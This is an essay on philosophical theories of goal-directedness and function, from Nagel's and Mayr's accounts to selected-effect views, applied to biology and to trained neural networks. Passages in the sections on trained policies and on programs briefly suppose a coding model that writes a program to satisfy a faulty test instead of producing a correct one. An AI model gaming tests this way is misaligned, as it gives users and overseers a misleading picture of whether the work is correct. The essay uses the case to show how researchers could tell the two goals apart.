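# Biological accounts of goals and functions, and whether they apply to trained AI systems

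## What goals and functions are, and how neural networks are trained

Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood, and that a bacterium swims to find food. These statements are teleological, meaning that they explain a thing or a process by the end it serves. Such statements are common in biology and medicine, and philosophers have competing accounts of what makes them true. These accounts first dealt with hearts, wings and cells. The same question now arises for neural networks, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, because researchers also describe what a part of a network is for and what a whole system is trying to do.

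### Functions and goals

The statement about the heart ascribes a function, which is what a part or trait is for, as opposed to what it merely does. The heart also makes a beating sound and adds weight to the chest, but neither is its function. The statement about the bacterium ascribes a goal, which is an end that a whole system pursues.

The common gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* provides an example of both a goal and a function. It swims by turning long filaments called flagella, alternating straight runs with tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the nutrient concentration around it is rising, so over many runs it drifts toward food. Reaching food is the cell's goal, and propulsion is the function of the flagella, which have no goals of their own. Similarly, the philosopher Matthew Tugby writes in *Teleology* that a household thermostat as a whole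 is arguably a goal-directed system, and that the function of the metal strip inside it is to gauge temperature.

Philosophers disagree about whether functions depend on goals. Tugby defends the view that a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to, so a system without goals would have no parts with functions. The best-known rival accounts define function with hardly any mention of goals. If one of those is right, a part of a neural network could have a function even if the network has no goals.

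The word "function" has other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns an output to each input, and every neural network computes a function in that sense. Biologists also contrast "form and function", where function means little more than the activity that a structure permits. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of the kneecap, whose form is its shape and connections and whose function, in this thin sense, is extending the knee. A crushed kneecap no longer permits that activity, but in the thin sense it has only changed, not malfunctioned.

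### Why purposes troubled biologists

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Aristotle thought that a complete explanation of an animal's structures requires knowing their purposes. He placed those purposes inside the organism, whereas Plato had attributed the living world to a divine craftsman. Immanuel Kant argued in 1790 that people cannot help understanding organisms as if they had purposes, but that these purposes are only apparent and result from the limits of human cognition. Charles Darwin then showed in 1859 how species could become well fitted to their ways of life without a benevolent creator. Commentators have disagreed ever since about whether Darwin eliminated teleology or gave it a new basis.

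Either way, biologists could no longer appeal to God to explain why the heart is for pumping, but they kept saying that it is. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out the objections that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr collected in 1988. Teleological talk seemed to need a special life force, such as the "entelechy" that the biologist Hans Driesch proposed in the early twentieth century. It seemed to need future causes, since pumping is supposed to explain the heart but can't happen until the heart exists. It also seemed to need a mind, although bacteria have no wishes and nobody designed the heart. Mayr added that life forces and future causes would put teleology in conflict with mechanistic explanation. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff later noted another complaint, that claims about purpose are impossible to test.

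These objections are not equally strong. Vitalism, the belief in life forces, has fallen out of favor, and biologists can talk about functions without it. They also test their claims about functions. T. M. Caro, for example, tested predictions from rival hypotheses about stotting, the stiff-legged leaping of gazelles. He concluded in 1986 that the strongest candidate for its function was still to signal to a predator that the gazelle has noticed it.

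Tugby answers the worry about future causes by pointing out that a teleological explanation does not imply that the future event ever happens. A knife is for cutting even if it never cuts anything, and an event that never happens cannot cause anything. This answers the worry about backwards causation, but it doesn't settle which present or past fact makes it true that the knife is for cutting. The maker's intentions are an obvious candidate, but the heart had no maker, and much of the modern literature is a search for something to take the maker's place. One popular proposal is that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favored it.

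### Three tests for an account of function

Philosophers usually judge an account of biological function by three tests. First, the account should show how citing a trait's function can help explain why the trait is there. Garson uses the example of zebra stripes. On the leading theory, tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces. Biologists who say that the stripes are for deterring biting flies mean to explain why zebras have stripes, and a list of everything stripes do would not explain this.

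The account should also distinguish functions from effects that are useful only by accident. Noses hold up glasses, which helps people who wear them, but holding up glasses is not a function of noses.

Finally, an account of function has to allow for malfunction, in which a thing fails to do what it is for but still has that function. A heart in cardiac arrest does not pump blood, but pumping is still its function, which is why a doctor can say that something has gone wrong with it. Nothing is wrong with a stone that does not pump blood, because pumping is not its function. Philosophers call this the normative side of function. Garson uses "normative" to mean only that a thing with a function can fail to perform it, and points out that much of medicine would make no sense if body parts could not fail in this way.

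Accounts that define a part's function by what it does now have the most trouble accommodating malfunction. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. A heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers may contribute too little to keep its owner alive. On Cummins's account, such a heart lacks the function rather than malfunctioning. Cummins accepted this result and rejected the test that an account of function must allow for malfunction. He also held that functions explain how an organism does what it does, not why a part is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the three tests are standard but not universally accepted. An account that fails one of them may therefore be mistaken, or it may describe a different notion of function that scientists also use.

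### Natural selection in outline

Natural selection requires, at minimum, that individuals in a population differ, that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and that individuals with some variants leave more offspring on average than individuals with others. When these conditions hold, the variants associated with more offspring become more common.

This can happen quickly. Suppose one animal in ten carries a variant, offspring always inherit it, and carriers leave 1.1 offspring for every one that other animals leave. In the next generation the share of carriers is (0.1 × 1.1) / (0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9), or about 10.9%. After fifty generations at the same rates it is about 93%. No step in the calculation refers to where the population is heading.

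Selection can keep a variant at a low frequency rather than spreading it through the whole population. Among ruffs, a wading bird, about 1% of males look like females, and selection can maintain a rare type like this. Garson still counts these males' unusual features as having functions.

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical rule for turning inputs into outputs, and its behavior depends on numbers called parameters, or weights. Large language models, which are networks that generate text, have billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. Engineers start with random values and adjust them by gradient descent, rather than choosing them by hand.

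This method needs a loss, a single number that is high when the network's outputs are bad by some chosen standard. The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Every training step moves each parameter a little in the opposite direction:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × gradient

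Suppose a toy network has one parameter, *w*, and a loss of (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 0 the gradient is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 0.6. The gradient there is −4.8, so the next step moves *w* to 1.08. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the loss is zero. In a real network each step uses a batch of examples, and the loss rarely reaches zero, but the rule is the same. As in natural selection, each step depends only on present conditions. But gradient descent repeatedly changes a single network rather than the make-up of a population.

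In supervised learning, the standard is a set of examples with correct answers, such as photographs with labels. Next-token prediction works similarly, but the answers come from ordinary text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. If the text is "the heart pumps blood" and the network assigned "blood" a probability of 0.25 after "the heart pumps", the loss at that point is about 1.39. If the probability were 0.5, the loss would be about 0.69.

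Reinforcement learning puts a score, the reward, in place of correct answers. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the cycle. The model produces responses to a prompt, each response receives a number for its quality, and training adjusts the parameters so that higher-scoring responses become more probable. For a mathematics problem, a program can compute the reward by checking the final answer. For matters of taste or helpfulness, developers often use a reward model, a second network that imitates human evaluations, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. The quantity that training raises usually has two parts:

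average of (reward ÷ constant) − distance from the starting model

The distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had before reinforcement learning began. Subtracting it makes the model less likely to produce garbled text or to earn reward without giving good answers. A "training objective" is any quantity that training lowers, such as a loss, or raises, such as a reward.

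Rewards can only act on responses that the model produces. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models only when their output contained one exact line from a film. Qwen2-7B, which produced the line about 3.5% of the time at first, made no progress for forty steps and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. With a reward that gives partial credit for near misses, a model can learn behavior that it almost never showed before. Selection has a similar limitation, since a variant must arise before it can spread.

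Developers train current language models first on prediction and then with a great deal of reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calls 2018 to 2023 the era of scaling up next-token prediction, or pretraining. OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Since then, the emphasis has shifted to training pretrained models further with reinforcement learning. Much of this training takes place in environments, simulated settings where a model carries out tasks and receives a score. In a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe these environments as central to how the leading companies train models, and cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

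Deployment, the use of a model after training, normally leaves the parameters fixed. The company copies them onto many computers and runs the model there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products that have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. During a conversation, the model's answers change as the text it receives grows, but losses and rewards no longer change its parameters. Further training produces a new set of parameters and usually a new version of the model.

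Suppose that researchers examine one component of such a model, meaning a part to which they assign a role, and find that it makes the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. Repeating names may be what the component is for, as pumping is what the heart is for, or it may just be something the component does. Suppose also that the model, when writing a program, revises its code after every failed test until all the tests pass. Passing the tests may be its goal, as food is the bacterium's, or "goal" may just be a convenient word for what happened. More observations will not settle either case until it is clear which facts, if any, could give a trained system functions or goals. These might be facts about how training went, what the component now contributes, what the developers intended, how the system responds to obstacles, or whether it keeps itself in existence.

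## Nagel's analysis of goal-directed behavior

On one account, a system has a goal because of how it responds to obstacles. A falcon chasing a pigeon changes course when the pigeon turns, and a heat-seeking missile does the same when its target turns. In the 1940s and 1950s, several scientists and philosophers argued that the falcon and the missile share a property, goal-directedness, which depends on how each now works and not on whether natural selection or an engineer produced it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who developed one of the best-known versions of this view, called it the system-property view.

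### From Sommerhoff to Nagel

In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues equated purpose with control by negative feedback, in which a system's output affects its next input and the system uses that input to reduce its error. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), focused instead on the match between responses and circumstances. Tugby (2024) notes in *The property of goal-directedness* that Sommerhoff defined this match counterfactually, by what the system would have done in other circumstances. For example, a falcon chasing a pigeon turns right when the pigeon does, but would have turned left if the pigeon had turned left. R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), emphasized the variety of conditions under which a system reaches the same outcome.

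Nagel built on this work in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in "Teleology Revisited", his 1977 lectures at Columbia University. According to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the lectures defended the system-property view against two rivals, on which a goal requires an intention or, as Mayr held, a program. Nagel took two features of behavior as the marks of a goal:

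- Plasticity: the system can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes.
- Persistence: when something threatens to prevent that end, the system makes compensating changes and stays on course, at least within limits.

The formal version starts with a system S and a state G that S can be in. The variables A, B and C describe the parts of S, and sometimes its environment, and their values together determine whether S is in G. Suppose S is in G, and A then changes enough that S would leave G if B and C stayed the same. S is goal-directed toward G if, for every such change in A within some range, B or C changes in a way that keeps S in G or returns it to G. The range can be narrow or wide, so goal-directedness comes in degrees.

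Nagel also required the variables to be independent. Within limits, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any values of the others at that moment. This is consistent with B having to change when A does, because Nagel meant that the laws of nature must leave the variables free and that the system's construction must link them. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine, spread apart as the engine speeds up, and thereby reduce the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because the linkage is what connects the two.

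### Body temperature as an example

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat. Suppose that the body loses 10 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air. Shivering adds heat and sweating removes it, so, in watts:

net heat gain = 100 + shivering − sweating − 10 × (body temperature − air temperature)

Let G be a body temperature between 36.5°C and 37.5°C. In air at 27°C, a body at 37°C loses exactly the 100 watts it produces, so it doesn't need to shiver or sweat. If the air cools to 17°C, the loss rises to 200 watts. Without compensation, the body would cool to 27°C, which is fatal.

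Now suppose that shivering adds 500 watts for every degree that body temperature falls below 37°C, and that sweating removes 500 watts for every degree above it. In air at 17°C the body then settles at about 36.8°C, with about 98 watts of shivering. In air at 37°C it settles at about 37.2°C, whereas without sweating it would heat up to 47°C. If neither response can exceed 200 watts, the body stays in G at air temperatures from about 7°C to 47°C, and this simplified system is goal-directed over that range.

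The system is plastic because it can return to G from above or below and by different means. It is persistent because it stays in G while the air temperature changes. It also meets the independence requirement, since no law of physics makes muscles shiver in cold air. Cold air normally triggers shivering through temperature sensors and nerves. General anesthesia suppresses this response, so a patient's muscles can stay still in a cold room.

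### Balls, pendulums and the independence requirement

A ball in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone pushes it. A pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point even if a gust of wind disturbs it. Nagel did not want to count these as goal-directed, because then almost any process that restores an equilibrium would count, and few such processes would be excluded.

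The independence requirement is supposed to exclude systems like pendulums. When a pendulum with a one-kilogram bob is 10 degrees from the vertical, gravity pulls the bob back along its arc with a force of about 1.7 newtons. At 20 degrees, the force is about 3.4 newtons. Under the laws of mechanics, the angle determines the force, so the disturbance and the correction are not independent.

Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that no reading of the requirement correctly separates goal-directed systems from other systems. If a system needs only two independent variables, then a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies as goal-directed, because air temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the restoring forces to coordinate with each other would exclude the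 magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude one of Nagel's own examples, the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it, but they respond to the blood, not to each other.

Nagel replied that the system's structure must bring about the balance between disturbance and correction, as it does in the governor. Bedau answers that a bowl has a structure too, and that if someone shatters it, the marble no longer rolls back. This is a serious problem for Nagel, because his requirement excludes the marble only if the shape of the bowl counts as a fixed background to the laws of motion while the governor's linkage counts as part of the system. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, adds that independence is relative to the laws that scientists know at the time, a point Nagel accepted.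 Advances in physics could therefore change how the same system is classified.

Requiring negative feedback works better in ordinary cases, since nothing in the bowl detects the marble's position and uses that information to correct it. Bedau thinks that adding complexity of any kind misses the point. He imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, which is very complicated but has no goal. In his view, the marble lacks a goal because nothing benefits from its motion. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's motion would benefit the animal and would serve a goal. But the marble would move exactly as before, so accepting Bedau's proposal means giving up the idea that a system's behavior and organization are enough to give it a goal.

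### Goals that a system never reaches

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem in 1963. A cat crouching at an empty mousehole is trying to catch a mouse, although its behavior does not lead to one by any route. Scheffler added that if the goal need not be reached, the behavior fits too many goals. Crouching at the hole is compatible with waiting for a mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream.

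The natural reply is that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, and would change direction when the mouse did. Tugby argues that there are counterexamples in both directions. Suppose that the cat's owner would put down some salmon at the moment a mouse appeared, and that the cat would prefer the salmon. Then the cat would not catch the mouse, but catching it is still the goal of its crouching now. Conversely, the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it is not waiting for cream. A defender can add "unless something interferes", but has to say what counts as interference. A complete list would be endless, and "anything that prevents the outcome" would make the claim trivially true.

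These counterexamples count against the definition more than against the practice of testing for goals. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that the plankton follow light intensity, although the advantage of doing so is probably something that normally comes with it, such as avoiding predators. Experiments can thus separate two outcomes that normally occur together, but they cannot distinguish between hypotheses that make the same predictions for every condition tested.

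Nagel's analysis also has difficulty with miscalibrated systems. If a faulty thermostat set to 20°C reliably holds a room at 25°C, the analysis implies that its goal is 25°C and that it is succeeding. Bedau makes the general point that a defective system would count as directed at the wrong goal. To say that the thermostat is failing, one needs a standard from outside the analysis, such as the thermostat's design.

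Okasha concludes that the system-property view has arguably failed, and that the best hope for an objective account is to appeal to an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behavior. Tugby explores the possibility that goal-directedness is a real power of certain systems, which explains the counterfactuals instead of consisting in them. Either proposal might determine what the cat is waiting for. Plasticity and persistence would still be useful evidence, since they can show that an outcome did not depend on one particular set of conditions.

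### Field theory

More recently, Babcock and McShea have kept plasticity and persistence but looked for the source of both outside the system. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, they argue that explaining goal-directedness requires fields as well as a breakdown of the system into mechanisms. A field is a larger structure that surrounds an entity and directs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gradient of gene expression in an embryo, which directs the cells within it without fully determining what they do. A cell that strays is still inside the gradient, which can direct it back. The field already exists, so the explanation doesn't require a future goal to act on the present.

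The theory also fits the bacterium from the previous section, because the nutrient gradient it swims in gives it a direction even if it dies on the way. The cat is harder to explain, since mice don't form a field around it as nutrients do around the bacterium. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, allow for fields inside an agent, and hold that its degree of agency depends on how many of these fields it has and how deeply they are nested.

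Field theorists apply the account to both living and nonliving things, and even to long evolutionary trends such as growth in body size. McShea and Babcock reject the sharp division between systems that can seek things and systems that cannot, so on their view a ball in a bowl can have a goal to a very slight degree.

García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that field theory counts far too many physical processes as goal-directed. He distinguishes "terminal" processes, which run toward higher entropy, from "targeted" ones, which use the same physical tendencies to stay away from equilibrium. Living things are targeted, and they generate some of their own guidance, whereas field theory models all guidance on an artifact directed from outside. A field theorist can reply that the ball and the cell differ greatly in degree. This does not fully answer the objection,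 because a cell's maintenance of its own organization differs in kind from what the ball does. But the distinction between terminal and targeted processes may describe life better than it describes goal-directedness, because a homing missile does nothing to maintain itself, and its pursuit of a target was among the standard cases that the theory of goal-directedness had to explain.

### Trained policies and training runs

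In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that selects actions based on observations. The language model that revises its code until all the tests pass is an example. Let G be the state in which all the tests pass. Suppose a researcher inserts a bug that makes a working program fail its tests. The tests would keep failing if the model did nothing, so if it repairs the bug, it has compensated for the disturbance. The researcher can insert a hundred different bugs, or remove the model's usual debugging tool, and count how often the model still restores G.

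A policy that does well in such trials passes Nagel's test, though strictly the system that passes is the policy together with the code and tools it acts on. No law of nature pairs a particular bug with a particular repair, and the same network with random parameters would output gibberish. The trained parameters connect the two, as the linkage does in the steam engine. A network that labels a single photograph does not pass, because its output does not affect its next input, so it cannot correct a disturbance.

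Scheffler's second objection applies here as well. Passing the tests and writing a correct program usually go together, so the model's success fits both goals. Researchers can distinguish the two goals by including a test whose expected answer is wrong. If the model makes its program give the wrong answer, that is evidence that it is directed toward passing tests. If it keeps the program correct and reports the faulty test, that is evidence that it is directed toward correctness, at least in conditions like these.

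Training is a different system, and its candidate for G is a low loss. In the toy network from the previous section, with a loss of (*w* − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, each step reduces the distance between *w* and 3 by a fifth. After twenty steps, a run that starts at 0 has reached about 2.97 and one that starts at 10 has reached about 3.08. If someone then sets *w* to 5, ten more steps bring it back to about 3.21. Runs of a large network from different random starting values also usually reach similarly low losses, though with different parameters. Training is therefore plastic, and persistent within limits. For example, with a step size of 1.1, the toy network overshoots 3 by more at each step and never settles.

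Whether training meets the independence requirement depends on what counts as fixed. Given the update rule, the distance from 3 determines the next step exactly, just as a pendulum's angle determines the force on it. But unlike the law of nature that governs the pendulum, the update rule is a program that engineers can interrupt. They can let the computer go on calculating gradients while preventing it from changing the parameters, which is like disconnecting the governor. The running training process therefore meets Nagel's requirement too. Meeting it means less for training than for a capable policy, because training makes the same kind of correction at every step, and its path resembles that of a marble rolling through syrup, while a capable policy can compensate for many kinds of disturbance in many ways.

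Neither result shows where a goal came from. Nagel's analysis concerns how a system is organized now, and a system that came together by accident could satisfy it. Two networks with identical parameters would do equally well in the trials with bugs, even if one came from reinforcement learning and the other from an extremely lucky choice of random numbers. A designer's intentions do not settle what a system's goal is either. Tugby cites Wiener and Arturo Rosenblueth's 1950 point that a weapon could turn out to be organized to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's wishes. A model's persistence in getting tests to pass might come from rewards, from learning to predict programmers' writing, or from an instruction in its prompt. To find out which, researchers would have to change the prompt or compare models with different training histories.

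## Mayr's analysis of goals as programs

Mayr thought that a bird's migration has a goal because it is controlled by a program inside the bird. The program exists before the journey starts, so the arrival doesn't have to cause the journey that precedes it, and the migration has a goal even if the bird dies on the way. Mayr identified goals by what starts the behavior, rather than by how a system responds to disturbances, as Nagel had.

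### Pittendrigh's new word

Mayr called such behavior "teleonomic", a word he took from Colin Pittendrigh, a biologist who studied daily rhythms in animals. In a 1958 book chapter, Pittendrigh complained that biologists would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. They feared that the second wording implied that the future eggs caused the turtle to come ashore. Pittendrigh replied that one can describe behavior as directed at an end without claiming that the end causes it, and he proposed "teleonomic" for end-directed systems to make this clear. The psychologist Floyd Allport had coined "teleonomy" for a similar purpose in 1937, though there is no evidence that Pittendrigh knew of it.

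According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the feedback theory of Wiener and his colleagues inspired Pittendrigh's term "teleonomic". Engineers could build machines that sought targets, and nobody thought those machines contained a life force. But Pittendrigh applied the term much more widely than the engineers would have. He held that anything organized, even an army or a room, is organized toward some end, and that living things are organized toward survival and reproduction. In this usage the word means little more than "adapted", so a turtle's shell is as teleonomic as its walk up the beach.

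### Mayr's definition and divisions

In 1961, Mayr restricted the word "teleonomic" to systems that operate on the basis of a program, or code of information. In *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis* (1974), he applied it to processes and behavior instead of systems. He called a process teleonomic if it owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program, which he defined as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a given end. He kept this analysis in a 1988 revision of the paper.

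A teleonomic process therefore needs an endpoint as well as a program. Okasha gives some of Mayr's examples: the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, a bacterium's movement toward oxygen, and a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched. Each process stops when it reaches its endpoint.

Mayr contrasted these with "teleomatic" processes, which reach an end simply by physical law. A falling stone stops at the ground, and red-hot iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) adds that a rainstorm ends but has no goal. A fertilized egg does have a goal, the adult, because the process anticipates the adult from the start.

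Mayr put adapted features, such as hearts and antlers, in a separate category. Blood circulation is a teleonomic process and the heart is an organ that carries it out, but the heart itself does not seek anything. Okasha agrees, pointing out that one can ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is. Similarly, a torpedo in storage is not pursuing a target, although it could after launch. Mayr reserved "purposive" for behavior that results from a mental representation of a goal, which he thought was common in mammals and birds.

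Mayr accepted that feedback helps a process reach its end more precisely, but denied that it determines what the end is. A thermostat's feedback keeps a room near 20°C because a person set the dial to 20°C. Unlike Nagel, Mayr can therefore say that the faulty thermostat that holds the room at 25°C is failing. But his answer treats the dial's position as an instruction for 20°C, even though in this thermostat that position produces 25°C. Mayr needs to explain what makes something an instruction for one end when it causes another.

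Mayr also denied that evolution has a goal, since natural selection favors present success and no program specifies where a lineage is heading. He distinguished how a program works from how it originated. His 1961 example was a warbler that left Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire on the night of August 25. The immediate causes of its departure were the shortening days, which had made it ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that arrived that day. The remote causes were the lack of insects in winter and the long process of selection that had made warblers respond to such cues. Because Mayr counted a program's operation among the immediate causes and its origin among the remote ones, a computer's program can make behavior goal-directed just as a bird's can, despite their different origins.

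### Closed and open programs

A closed program is complete in the genes, while an open program can take in information during the animal's life. Young cowbirds recognize their own species through a closed program. Cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of other species, so a young cowbird may grow up among song sparrows. Once it is independent, it seeks out other young cowbirds, although it has never seen one, because it inherits a specification of what to look for. A newly hatched gosling has an open program for recognizing its parent. It inherits only a readiness to learn what to follow, and it accepts as its parent the first moving thing that it can follow, which may be a person.

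Mayr thought that most complex animal behavior results from open programs. A salmon needs one because its genes cannot specify which stream it will hatch in. Instead, the young salmon learns the smell of its stream before it leaves for the sea. Even an open program limits what an animal can learn, at what age it can learn it, and how long it remembers it.

Nagel found the notion of an open program obscure, and the salmon example illustrates the problem. If a salmon learns its destination from experience, its inherited program does not contain the whole goal. Mayr could reply that the program specifies a return to whichever stream the fish has learned. This is reasonable for salmon, but the program specifies less of the goal as experience supplies more of it.

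### Dice, clocks and the knee reflex

Mayr deliberately defined programs broadly enough to include those of machines. His examples include a clock that strikes the hour and the weight inside a loaded die, which he thought was perhaps the simplest program. The die is an awkward example because, once thrown, it falls and rolls under the same laws as a stone and makes no corrections. A pebble that happens to be heavier on one side also tends to come to rest with that side down. Mayr could say that a cheat put the weight in the die for a purpose, whereas nobody arranged the pebble. But if the cheat's purpose is what makes the weight a program, then a bird's DNA is not a program, because nobody arranged it for a purpose.

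Nagel raised a similar problem about the clock. Its gears follow the laws of mechanics as strictly as a falling stone does, so if the stone has no goal because it falls automatically, the clock should have none either. Mayr's best reply is that the clock has a program and the stone does not. The distinction then depends entirely on what counts as a program, and the term is too broad if it includes the weight in a loaded die.

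According to Nagel, even processes that clearly depend on an organism's program may not be goal-directed. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches, nerves in the spinal cord make it contract, and the leg kicks. Genes help to build this circuit, but the kick is not aimed at anything. The reflex helps to keep a standing person's knee from buckling, which is a good reason to say that it has a function, but the kick in the doctor's office is not an attempt to reach any state.

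Nagel's main objection was that observers cannot see the program, so they must use something else to judge whether a process has a goal. People knew that birds migrate to warmer places long before anyone knew about DNA. Okasha replies that Nagel confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. People could also recognize water before they knew its chemical composition. The reply is correct, but it doesn't remove Mayr's difficulty with the reflex or the die. Mayr's definition of a program already mentions "a given end", so it cannot identify goal-directed processes unless something else determines which end a program is for.

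### Doubts about genetic programs

The idea of a genetic program goes back to two 1961 papers, one by Mayr and one by the molecular biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod. Peluffo (2015) points out in *The “Genetic Program”* that neither paper contains that exact phrase. Jacob and Monod had studied how some genes in *E. coli* regulate others, and they concluded that the genome contains a coordinated program for making proteins as well as blueprints for the proteins themselves. Mayr went much further, writing in 1982 that genetic programs control all manifestations of development and life. Jacob told a television interviewer in 1979 that human chromosomes contain the instructions for making a child, but that biologists had no idea what language those instructions were in.

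Critics doubt that the genome deserves this special role. Peluffo cites Evelyn Fox Keller's 2000 argument that one could equally regard the cell as the program and DNA as data. A person's nerve cells and liver cells contain nearly identical DNA but behave differently because different genes are active in them. Other critics stress physical forces in the embryo and the effects of the environment. In many turtles, for instance, nest temperature determines whether an egg develops into a male or a female.

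A defender of genetic programs needs some way to distinguish an instruction from an ordinary cause. They can say that the turtle's genome contains a conditional instruction to develop as a female if the nest is warm, but by this standard almost anything that responds to its surroundings would have a program. The structure of water, for example, would contain an instruction to freeze in the cold.

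A stretch of DNA might count as a program for laying eggs because natural selection favored it for what it led turtles to do. Pittendrigh suggested something like this in 1993, when he called the genome a program and natural selection, which he pictured as "Darwin's Demon", the programmer. Mayr could not easily accept this proposal, because it makes the DNA a program only by virtue of its history, whereas he wanted to define a teleonomic process by how it works now.

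In 2023 the philosophers Max Dresow and Alan Love reviewed the history of "teleonomy" and concluded that biology probably does not need the word. They regard it as a product of the mid-twentieth century, when biologists wanted to distance themselves from vitalists such as Driesch. Its users never agreed on what it covered. Mayr applied it to processes controlled by a program, the biologist George Williams used it for the study of adaptation, and Monod used it for the basic "project" of living things, reproducing their kind. From the 1970s, philosophers also showed that explanations by natural selection can be both causal and teleological, which removed much of the need for a word to replace "teleology".

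Dresow and Love accept that "teleonomy" could still name goal-directed behavior rather than explanations that cite goals, but they think context usually makes the difference clear. They also doubt that we can use genetic programs to distinguish goal-directed processes from others. Their case against the word is persuasive, but it does not rule out the idea that a system has a goal because something inside it specifies an end in advance. Okasha keeps that idea without relying on genes in his proposal about inner states that represent goals.

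### What the program would be in a trained network

When a language model revises code until all the tests pass, several different things could be the program that Mayr's definition requires. The fact that the model runs on a computer doesn't settle which one it is.

The training code is a program in the ordinary sense. It guides the training run, but the finished model works without it. A training run is a better candidate for a teleonomic process than evolution is, because engineers write down in advance how it will proceed. But a low loss may not be the run's endpoint in Mayr's sense. His teleonomic processes stop when they reach their goals, whereas engineers often stop training after a fixed number of steps, whatever the loss.

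Within the training code, the loss function comes closest to specifying an end, since it determines which outputs count as better. This is an end of training, so deleting the loss function afterward would not change how the model revises code. Like the selection that shaped the warbler, the loss function helps explain why the model has its parameters but does not guide the model in use. The end it specifies can also differ from the model's apparent goal. For example, the loss in next-token prediction does not depend on whether any code passes its tests.

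The parameters do guide the finished model, since they exist before it begins work and its ability to repair programs depends on them. Strictly, the software that runs the network is the program and the parameters are data. Keller suggested a similar division between cells and DNA, and in a network it is literally true. But the same software can run networks that behave very differently, and their parameters explain the difference.

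It is harder to say what goal the parameters specify. No single parameter represents "make the tests pass". Researchers can look for a pattern of activity in the network that represents this goal and test whether altering the pattern redirects the model's behavior. Without such evidence, they know that the parameters cause the behavior but not that they contain instructions that specify its goal. The parameters of a network that labels a single photograph also determine its output, but that network is no more working toward a goal than the kicking leg is.

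A prompt can state an end, such as "Make all the tests pass." This instruction exists before the model starts work, and a different one would lead to different behavior. But the prompt guides the model only through the model's parameters, just as a target setting guides a torpedo only if the torpedo's machinery responds to it. The model may also pursue an end that the prompt does not state. For example, the prompt may ask for a correct program, and the model may instead write one that satisfies a faulty test. Some prompts, such as the opening lines of a story, state no end.

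The parameters and the prompt together come closest to what Mayr described, and they resemble an open program. A model's parameters stay the same during a conversation, just as a gosling's genes stay the same when it learns which animal to follow. The parameters and the genes also limit what can be learned. If a prompt lists several words with their letters reversed and then gives a new word, a capable model can reverse that one too. It learns the rule from the prompt, using an ability to pick up such rules that comes from its parameters.

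There are also large differences. A gosling forms a lasting attachment during a short period after hatching. A model can pick up new information at any point in a conversation, but the information does not carry over to the next one unless software stores it and adds it to a later prompt. Experience also determines which animal the gosling follows, but not whether it tries to follow one. A prompt can supply the goal itself, so a model with the same parameters can repair a computer program in one conversation and look for ways to break it in another. Because the parameters alone don't determine such a model's goal, researchers also have to examine the prompt and its effect on the model's behavior.

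## Functions as effects that were selected for

Mayr defined a goal without mentioning how its program originated. In contrast, the most influential accounts of function are etiological, meaning that they make a thing's function depend on the history that explains why the thing exists. On these accounts, the heart is for pumping because pumping in earlier animals is part of the reason hearts exist now. The leading version appeals to natural selection. García-Valdecasas and Deacon, in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, describe it as the most widely accepted etiological account in biology, although they reject it.

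### Wright's formula and the gas leak

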